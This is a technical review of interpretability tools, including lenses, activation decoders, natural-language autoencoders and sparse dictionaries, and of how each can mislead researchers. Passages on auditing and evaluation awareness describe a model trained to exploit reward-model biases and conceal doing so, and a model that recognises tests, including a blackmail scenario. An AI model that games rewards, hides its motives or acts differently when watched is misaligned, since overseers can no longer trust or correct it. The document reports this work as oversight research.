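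The J-lens averages a direction's effects over many prompts, so it can produce an English label even when vector lengths don't differ. Suppose a language-neutral concept of bigness raises the score of "big" by 1 in English prompts and the score of 大 by 1 in Chinese prompts, with no effect on the other word. If 90 of 100 prompts are in English and 10 are in Chinese, the average effect is 0.9 on "big" and 0.1 on 大. The lens would rank "big" first even when the model was answering in Chinese. One could measure this effect by building one lens from English prompts and another from Chinese prompts, then applying both to the same activations.

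### Languages without words

Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with a method that does not use the vocabulary. At each layer, they collected activations from texts in each candidate language and fitted a bell-shaped cluster to each set. The method gives each language a probability based on how closely a new activation matches its cluster. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, it gave more probability to the question's language, and less to English, than the logit lens did. The difference was largest between about half and three-quarters of the way through the network, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

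The cluster method has its own bias. It learns from texts that differ in script and tokenisation as well as language, so it may respond to traces of the input unrelated to the concept. It also has to divide its probability among the candidate languages, even when an activation belongs to none of them. On another dataset, increasing the number of candidates from 9 to 21 made the method choose a language other than the text's own more often.

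The clustering method still temporarily assigned many activations in Aya-23 to English. In Apertus, when it did not assign activations to the language of the question, it mostly assigned them to languages other than English. So some models do lean towards English even when the measurement does not depend on output vectors, but the logit lens makes this tendency look stronger. Bayazit and colleagues did not change any activations and say they cannot determine which method better reflects the model's computation.

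The tuned lens also returned less English in their tests, but this may be because it is trained to match the final output and so could turn an English word in the middle layers into the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

Behavioural results are even harder to connect with activations. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, and concluded that models rely on the input language for internal processing as well as output. But a translation can lose details before the model sees the question, whereas a model that translates internally still has the original text.

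In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3-32B while it answered questions normally, and subtracted the average while it played assigned characters. They did this for each of 31 languages, which gave a direction in each that separates the model's usual assistant behaviour from role-play. Before describing these directions in words, they compared them with the English one. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web.

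Random variation explains little of the gap for Swahili. Two independent estimates of the English direction had a cosine of 0.969, and two independent estimates of the Swahili direction had a cosine of 0.886. If the true directions were identical and the errors unrelated, an English and a Swahili estimate should have a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93, far above the measured 0.378. Some of the difference could come from the translated prompts, which a language model produced and no human checked, or from how well the model plays characters in each language.

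Yoo and colleagues then described each direction as a sum of J-lens vectors. The first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. The lens therefore gave nearly all the directions similar English labels, although the directions differed considerably. A researcher who saw only the words could conclude that the model has the same assistant representation in every language.

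## Decoders that describe activations in sentences

A natural-language decoder is a language model that receives an activation and writes a description of it. The description can state how things relate, for example that a dog bit a man, which a ranked list of tokens can't do. The decoder also isn't limited to a set of candidate phrases, as Concept Lens is, so it can write that a text looks like a crossword clue. However, patterns the decoder learned in its earlier training on text can override the information in the activation.

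### Asking a language model about an activation

Patchscopes, which Kaplan and colleagues used to recover split words, needs no extra training. A researcher runs a text through the model she wants to study and copies an activation. She then gives a decoder, usually a copy of the same model, a prompt such as "The color of x is" and replaces the activation at "x" with the copied one. The decoder's continuation is the description. SelfIE, a method from the same period, also inserts an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation.

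Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training the decoder works much better. The LatentQA dataset makes this possible by pairing activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know. For instance, if a user has told the target model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, the researchers know what the decoder should answer when asked how the assistant engages the user. Activation oracles are also trained on other tasks, such as classifying texts and reproducing the words that came before an activation. A researcher can ask an oracle what language a text is in, or whether the target model is aware of being tested.

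The question put to a decoder can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions, their activation oracles' scores shifted by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a response concerning electronic locks, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Training a decoder also requires activations whose contents researchers already know, and these may differ from the ones they want to investigate.

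### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed the natural-language autoencoder (NLA) to avoid the need for questions and known answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and returns a vector, AR(z), which should be as close to h as possible. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

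loss = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

All activations are scaled to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey their length. The researchers express the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA reduced this to 0.15, its FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

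Both models start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then favoured descriptions that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's starting behaviour.

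Claude saw the texts but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the target model represents. Its instructions suggested features such as genre, style and sentence structure, and required the last feature to describe the end of the text. The NLA's later descriptions kept the summaries' format of short paragraphs with topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

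### When the decoder's expectations win

Suppose a decoder has two possible descriptions, A and B. Without the activation, it gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05. The activation is five times as likely if B is correct. By Bayes' rule, B's new probability is

(0.05 × 5) / (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.25 / 1.20 ≈ 0.21

The activation has raised B's probability fourfold, but a decoder that always writes the most likely description will still write A. It would write B only if the activation were more than 19 times as likely under B as under A. The calculation is correct if A really is 19 times as common as B, but a researcher who reads only the description can't tell that the activation was evidence for B.

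Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, found errors of this kind. They gave a model sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and copied the activation at "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" Patchscopes could still answer "green". Across four models, it did worse on objects with a strongly expected colour than on other objects, with an average drop of 18.84 per cent. On Llama-3-8B, when the question named two options, it gave the correct, unusual colour in only 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

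Their remedy, BALOR, measures the decoder's expectation by asking the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of the copied activation. It then corrects each token's score:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with activation − α × score without it

In the example with A and B, the odds for B are 5 to 19 with the activation and 1 to 19 without it. If α = 1, the corrected odds are (5/19)² ÷ (1/19) = 25/19, which gives B a probability of 0.57. In effect, the correction counts the activation's evidence twice. On Llama-3-8B, BALOR raised the share of correct colours from 23.4 to 56.4 per cent.

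In these tests, however, the correct answer was always the unusual one. Copying an activation might make the object harder for the decoder to recognise, which would make the decoder less likely to answer "green" even if the activation contained nothing about purple. BALOR would amplify that change too. Testing it on green broccoli as well would show whether it recovers the colour from the activation or just makes unexpected answers more likely.

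### A baseline that sees only the text

A decoder can also give a correct answer without revealing anything new about the target model. Suppose the target model reads a text about the United States and the decoder correctly names the dollar as the country's currency. The target model may have retrieved "dollar", or the decoder may have recognised the United States in the activation and supplied the currency itself.

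Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders, including currencies, athletes' sports and the makers of products. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy:

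| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The decoders do use the activations. They never see the text, so they must learn from the activations which country or athlete it mentions. But we can't tell from the scores whether they read anything beyond that. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary model along with the question. The ordinary model did about as well on average as the trained decoder, so the activations contain enough of the text to explain the decoder's success.

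The same limitation applies to several of the tests in the NLA study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them. They use the tests to compare NLAs at different stages of training and don't claim that the NLA reveals something the text doesn't.

### Decoders that know something else

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, which included their favourite foods, sports and games. In one version, each person's details fitted what their name suggested. The trained decoder named the right country for 72 per cent of these people, although it had never learned about them. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people and trained a new target model, accuracy fell to 3 per cent. The decoder's answers now matched the original details better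 than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the decoder was apparently guessing from the names.

In another version, both the names and the details were invented, so there were no familiar associations to guess from. Li and colleagues varied which model had learned about these people. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes:

| Target model knows the people | Decoder knows the people | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
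|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| yes | yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| no | yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row is the clearest sign of an artifact. The target model had no information about these people, yet the decoders answered about as well as they did for a target model that had learned about them. The correct answers must have come from the decoder or from guessing. Guessing could account for part of the score because the dataset used for the last two rows has at most ten possible answers per attribute, and Patchscopes is marked correct if any of its many outputs contains the right one.

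The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. A linear probe trained on the activations of a knowledgeable target model averaged only 0.25 on the ten-answer dataset. The activations may have contained little information about a person's favourite food at the point where the researchers read them, in which case no decoder could have reported it. Li and colleagues also used models of about 8 billion parameters, so larger decoders might do better.

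### False details in NLA descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from such descriptions and compare them with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent about other details.

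Even the false claims were usually related to the text. True claims were more likely to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes rather than relying on individual details. These checks cover only claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's intentions in the same way, and those claims may well be wrong just as often.

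It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, 76 to 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

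Those figures probably overstate the number of false claims about the activation. The judge saw only the text up to the activation, so it could mark a correct statement about what the model was about to write as unsupported. Another model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Many of the claims may therefore be wrong in their details but still informative about the text.

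### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose the target model produces only two activations, h₁ for texts about dogs and h₂ for bread recipes. The verbaliser describes h₁ as "a text about trains" and h₂ as "a text about volcanoes". A reconstructor trained on these pairs learns to return h₁ for "trains" and h₂ for "volcanoes". The loss is zero and the FVE is 1, though both descriptions are false. Any two different descriptions would score equally well, because the loss depends only on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not on whether the description fits the text.

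In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue, more generally, that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still give a wrong account of it.

In a real NLA, the accurate summaries at the start of training and the penalty for drifting make such an arbitrary code less likely. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of replacing the accurate summaries with deliberately false ones written by Claude, using Qwen2.5-7B. The final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the usual method. But only 0.7 per cent of the claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6 per cent, so reinforcement learning had hardly corrected the false descriptions.

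The false summaries still contained some true information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor may therefore have used only a few true words from each summary.

The same study shows that training does remove some kinds of imposed content. It added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. Nothing in the training removes false names that vary with the activation, since they can help the reconstructor do this.

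In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA offered several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The surnames end like the correct one. A reconstructor could use that resemblance, but a reader would learn only that the text is about someone's real name.

An informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, posted on a forum in July 2026, measured how much the reconstructor relies on such details. A language model judged that about 90 per cent of the specific claims, such as names and numbers, had no support in the text. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind reduced the FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topics and style around them. The reconstructor thus depended more on the mostly false details than on the general description, although replacing a name also adds misleading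 information, which deleting it would not. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was noisy in individual texts.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared descriptions by using the reconstructor to turn each one into a vector and measuring which vector was closer to the activation. The activation's own description was closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it was closer than copies that differed by one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. That rate is barely distinguishable from chance, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

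The second comparison treats the NLA's own description as the true one. Such descriptions often contain false details, so some of the comparisons may have been between two wrong descriptions, which could explain a score near 50 per cent. Denamganaï also had another model paraphrase the descriptions, which barely affected reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The two models therefore seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, including the false details, rather than on a secret code in the exact wording.

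### Changing what the training rewards

The experiment on Qwen3.6-27B also added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the original text. After 800 further training steps, the share of specifics found in the text rose from 12.4 to 41.7 per cent, with almost no change in the FVE. If this holds for other models, false details are not necessary for good reconstruction. But the reward only requires an exact match, so a description that includes a person's name from the text could be rewarded even if its claims about that person are false.

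Denamganaï proposes training the NLA to distinguish true descriptions from closely matched false ones. This is hard because someone has to know which description is true. Claims about the text can be checked against the text, but there is no such reference for claims about a model's hidden plans.

Lek and colleagues point out another weakness of the usual loss. A true and informative description may not reduce it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. A reconstructor that then guesses (1, 0) has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The average error without the description is also 2.

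Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps. Lek and colleagues report that Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information on three models while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. They acknowledge that it still rewards predicting the activation rather than writing supported claims, so it could favour false wording.

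*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately and compares the NLA's own reconstructor with an independent one. It proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. This might produce more reliable descriptions, but they would describe the modified model, which could work differently from the original.

### Corroboration from outside the decoder

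Some NLA descriptions have led researchers to facts they could check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began to write in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In one case, "Russian" appeared in descriptions of activations at points before "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

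Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This strongly supports the NLA's account because the evidence came from the training data rather than another description.

The researchers also used the reconstructor to change the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the attempts produced the intended rhyme. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so adding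 the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised and pushed the activation to match the edit, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not name an odd number, so it must have affected something that influences the model's choice. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

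These edits are better evidence that the reconstructor works than that the verbaliser does, because the reconstructor can turn the difference between "reward" and "penalty" into a useful direction even if the verbaliser's original description was wrong.

### Finding a hidden motive

In an auditing game, a language-model agent investigates a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden motive. The target here was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it did so. The agent won if it discovered that the target had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

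Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the target's training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they had an NLA. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The success rate is low, but the agents had to find the cause of the behaviour, not just notice the chocolate. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because those agents quickly found the invented research anyway.

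The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights also contained what the target had learned from the invented research. In principle, it could have recognised an odd recipe and supplied the explanation from those weights, as Li and colleagues' decoders supplied facts about invented people. An NLA that began as a copy of the original Haiku would be a useful control.

Some evidence suggests the activations mattered. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models in general, and earlier research with a different tool also failed to find the general concept at later layers. If the explanation had come entirely from the decoder's memory, the layer should have made less difference. For an auditor, though, it may not matter much which copy of the target supplied the clue, as long as she can confirm it.

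### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express in its responses. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed signs of it. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

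These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because one description out of 50 showing signs of awareness is enough to count. If the descriptions were independent, signs of awareness in only about 0.6 per cent of them would produce a rate of 26 per cent (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the model's confidence that it is being tested, and recommend using them only for comparisons.

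Real coding work is a closer comparison for coding tests than ordinary conversations are. Two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This suggests a rate of 4 per cent for real coding work, although with so few transcripts the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

Test problems also look different from ordinary requests, which complicates probes for evaluation awareness too. One description counted as showing awareness called the text consistent with the SWE-bench format. The target model may have recognised the benchmark, or the verbaliser, which is also a Claude model, may have recognised its format in the activation and supplied the name.

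When the researchers rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise. The rewriting also changed the layout, which could explain the drops. The researchers also pushed activations towards or away from a direction calculated from prompts that stated whether the model was being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried, and layout can't explain this change because the task stayed the same. The experiment shows that the NLA can detect this direction when someone adds it, but not how often the model represents it otherwise.

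The NLA can also miss a model's awareness of being tested. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The random sample of 50 tokens could easily have missed the sentence stating the suspicion in a response of several thousand tokens, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to that sentence did not mention the suspicion either.

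## Sparse dictionaries: features without words, and the labels put on them

Lenses and decoders put an activation into words as they measure it. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that a small network learns from activations alone, and people or language models label the directions afterwards. Either step can introduce errors. The learning procedure can divide the activations in ways that the model doesn't, and a label can misdescribe a direction that the model uses.

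### More features than dimensions

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept, or feature, has its own direction f, and an activation x is a sum of the few that are present:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

Here m is much larger than the number of dimensions n, and most of the strengths a are zero.

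With more directions than dimensions, the directions can't all be orthogonal, so the dot product of x with f₁ gives a₁ plus interference from the other active features. If the directions are random in n dimensions, each active feature of strength 1 adds interference with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, has 2,304 dimensions. With 20 other features active, the total interference has a standard deviation of √(20/2304) ≈ 0.09, which is small next to a feature of strength 1. With 2,000 active, it is 0.93, and the dot product is almost useless as a measure of a₁. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

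### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths z, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, normally a vector of length 1. Training minimises

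E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)]

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active entries. λ sets the balance between them. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit; a TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest strengths. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

The SAE training objective doesn't refer to words or tokens, so an SAE can learn an entry for something that has no corresponding token. One commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* describes an entry that responds to a token's position in the text. Like an SAE, the J-space describes activations with a few directions, but each of its directions belongs to a vocabulary token.

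This independence makes a dictionary useful for checking a lens. If the J-lens returns "spider" and an entry learned without words is active on the same spider riddles, the two tools agree despite their different biases. If the lens returns noise in a layer where many entries respond consistently to some property of the text, the noise may come from the lens. Agreement is weaker evidence, though, if both tools are responding to a word in the prompt.

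### How the penalty moves a feature

The penalty can change what an entry appears to mean. Suppose a model stores "animal" along a and "dog" along d, two orthogonal vectors of length 1. A text about cats gives the activation a, and a text about dogs gives a + d. Both dictionaries in this table rebuild the two activations perfectly:

| Text | Activation | Penalty with entries a and d | Penalty with entries a and (a + d)/√2 |
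|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | a | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs | a + d | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Although only the first dictionary contains the model's own directions, the second scores better in training. An encoder can easily produce it. The "animal" entry computes a·x − d·x, which is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so it responds to cats, horses and birds but not to dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the dog entry has taken over part of the animal feature.

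A researcher could draw two wrong conclusions from this. She might think that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals. Or she might delete the "animal" entry while the model processes text about dogs, find no effect, and conclude that the model doesn't use the category, even though later layers could still be using a.

The number of entries matters too. Suppose songbirds give the activation (1, 0.3) and birds of prey give (1, −0.3). With room for one entry, the best choice is (1, 0), and each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.09. A second entry reduces the error to zero while still leaving only one entry active at a time. Whether "bird" appears as one feature or two therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. This is called feature splitting, and it would also happen if the birds were spread evenly between the two points.

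The encoder also restricts what an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design suits a particular arrangement of concepts and may miss others entirely. Standard ReLU encoders, and a variant called JumpReLU that learns a threshold for each entry, suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK encoders suit concepts that differ in angle and occupy the same number of dimensions.

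If a model stores temperature as a position x along one direction, a ReLU dictionary entry computes max(0, wx + b), which can only rise or only fall as x increases. The entry can respond to everything above 30 °C or everything below 10 °C, but it cannot respond only to lukewarm water. A missing "lukewarm" entry is therefore no evidence of whether the model distinguishes lukewarm water from hot and cold. If the model stored temperature along a curve instead, a flat boundary could separate the middle of the range from both ends, and a "lukewarm" entry might appear.

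### The days of the week

Some quantities need more than one direction. The days of the week repeat, for example, so a circle represents them better than a line. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary with four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every day exactly, but most days need two entries, and the average penalty is 1.27. A dictionary with one entry per day has a penalty of 1, so training pushes toward it if the dictionary has room for seven entries.

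The seven days of the week look like unrelated features in the dictionary. Only the angles between their entries show that they are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and days on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −0.90. A researcher who reads a list of entries and labels will miss this arrangement.

When a dictionary divides a continuous circle, such as the time of day, into separate entries, the borders between them are not in the data. If only one entry may be active at a time, four evenly spaced entries leave 18 per cent of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5 per cent, and 24 leave 0.6 per cent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of capturing such a shape. A group of entries can span the space that contains it, like the four entries above, or a method can treat concepts as points and sample landmarks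 along the shape. Standard SAEs instead assume that concepts are directions.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found circular features in real models by examining groups of SAE entries together. They grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months.

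A plot can't show whether a model uses the circle, so Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as naming the day two days after Monday. They found a plane in which the days form a circle and moved the activation to another day's position in it, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The answers tended to change as if the prompt had named the other day. This is good evidence that the models calculate with information in that plane, but weaker evidence that the shape is a circle, because the same edit would also work if the seven points formed a different pattern. The researchers had also supplied the days' order when they fitted the plane for these edits. The case for a circle therefore rests on this experiment together with the grouping of SAE entries, where nobody supplied the order.

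### Codebooks with a fixed number of symbols

A discrete codebook goes further than an SAE by replacing each activation with a single symbol. It learns a small set of vectors and assigns each activation to the nearest one. No words are involved, but the output is discrete even if the activations vary continuously.

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, applied an eight-symbol codebook to V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos. Liu compared pairs of actions that differ in grasp angle, object shape or timing. Symbol frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons, but knowing the action gave only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the symbol, out of a possible 3. The actions mostly shared the same symbols in different proportions, and Liu concludes that the model represents differences between actions as graded, without category boundaries.

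Liu also argues that any symbolic structure must come from V-JEPA 2, because its weights stayed fixed while the codebook was trained. Fixed weights ensure that the information comes from the model, but the codebook could still impose the boundaries between categories. Liu partly acknowledges this by listing forced clusters and codebook size among the method's biases.

### How an entry gets its name

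A dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries, so language models now write most of the labels. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It found the labels similar to human-written ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical procedure to label dictionary entries and score the labels. GPT-4o-mini was given up to 15 passages that strongly activated an entry and asked for a short description. A separate GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 new passages, 50 that activated the entry and 50 random ones that did not. The label's score was the second model's accuracy at telling the two groups apart.

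Labels that are too broad can do well on such a test. Suppose an entry responds only to dog breeds but is labeled "animals". All 50 activating passages mention animals. If one of the 50 random passages does too, the judge gets 99 of 100 right. The score would fall if the comparison passages were about cats and horses.

A label can also include a meaning that the examples don't support. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes an entry labeled "Prefixes or words starting with 'Re' often indicating repetition, return, or renewal". Its five example passages contain the names Kreep, Kreikas, Kreber, Kregen and Kreiger. The entry has an AUC of 0.961, where 0.5 is chance, on a different test, in which the judge sees marked tokens and decides whether the marks fit the description. The letters "re" are enough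 to pass this test, which doesn't check whether they have anything to do with renewal.

Another entry has a label about words with violent connotations and a score of 0.841. Four of its examples contain "slaughtered", but the fifth contains the place name Slaughtneil, so the entry seems to respond to a string of letters. A different entry has a label about short fragments of words and a score of 0.713. All five of its examples are about the company Procter & Gamble, which the label doesn't mention. A mediocre score may therefore mean that the label is bad even though the entry is easy to describe.

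The texts a researcher searches can also change the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an earlier language model, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated a single neuron. The sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, but the theme seemed to differ between collections for the same neuron.

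They attribute this partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection. For instance, a direction that responds to short lines containing numbers might look like a "recipe" direction in a cookbook and a "football results" direction in a newspaper. Each label could pass a test on new passages from its own source. The direction responds the same way in both cases, so the labels differ because of the choice of text. SAE labels have the same problem because they also come from top examples.

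### Dictionaries from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a method that reveals what training taught a model should give different results on it than on a trained model. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, keeping the trained input and output token vectors in only one of them. The third version used the models as saved before training.

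They trained a TopK SAE for each layer they studied, with 32 entries active at a time, and had a language model label and score 100 entries from each. The scores for random and trained networks were similar. As a control, they gave a trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that "dog" never had the same input vector twice. Scores fell to about chance. In the printed examples from layers 0 and 4 of the largest model, entries scored between 0.841 and 0.993 for the trained network and between 0.464 and 0.565 for the control.

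Random networks may score well in the control because they preserve the sparsity of their input. If an input is a sum of a few features, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, a random matrix W turns it into z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂). The directions change but the strengths, z₁ and z₂, don't, so the sum is just as sparse. A random network can therefore preserve each token's identity, which an SAE can then recover. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of random networks given toy data or word vectors, and found some evidence that random layers make data look sparser than it was.

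In all nine printed examples from random networks, the entry responds to a single token, such as "Fest", "small" or "tasks". The forum discussion of the study notes this about three of them and adds that such entries are the easiest to label. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained a dictionary on a small model with random weights. That dictionary had many single-token entries, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training adds structure beyond token frequencies.

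Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this. They found that each entry's activity was spread over more tokens in the later layers of trained networks, while in random networks the spread stayed low. Only the trained networks had entries that responded to many tokens and still fitted their labels well. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised version makes the narrower claim that a high average label score doesn't prove a dictionary has found learned computations.

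Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features among the individual coordinates of activations, without an SAE. Average scores on three models were between 0.76 and 0.84 after training and between 0.60 and 0.68 with random weights. In two of the random models, none of the 175 features tested reached the study's threshold of 0.75; in the third, 11 did. The study attributes the remaining signal in the random models to similarities between the input vectors.

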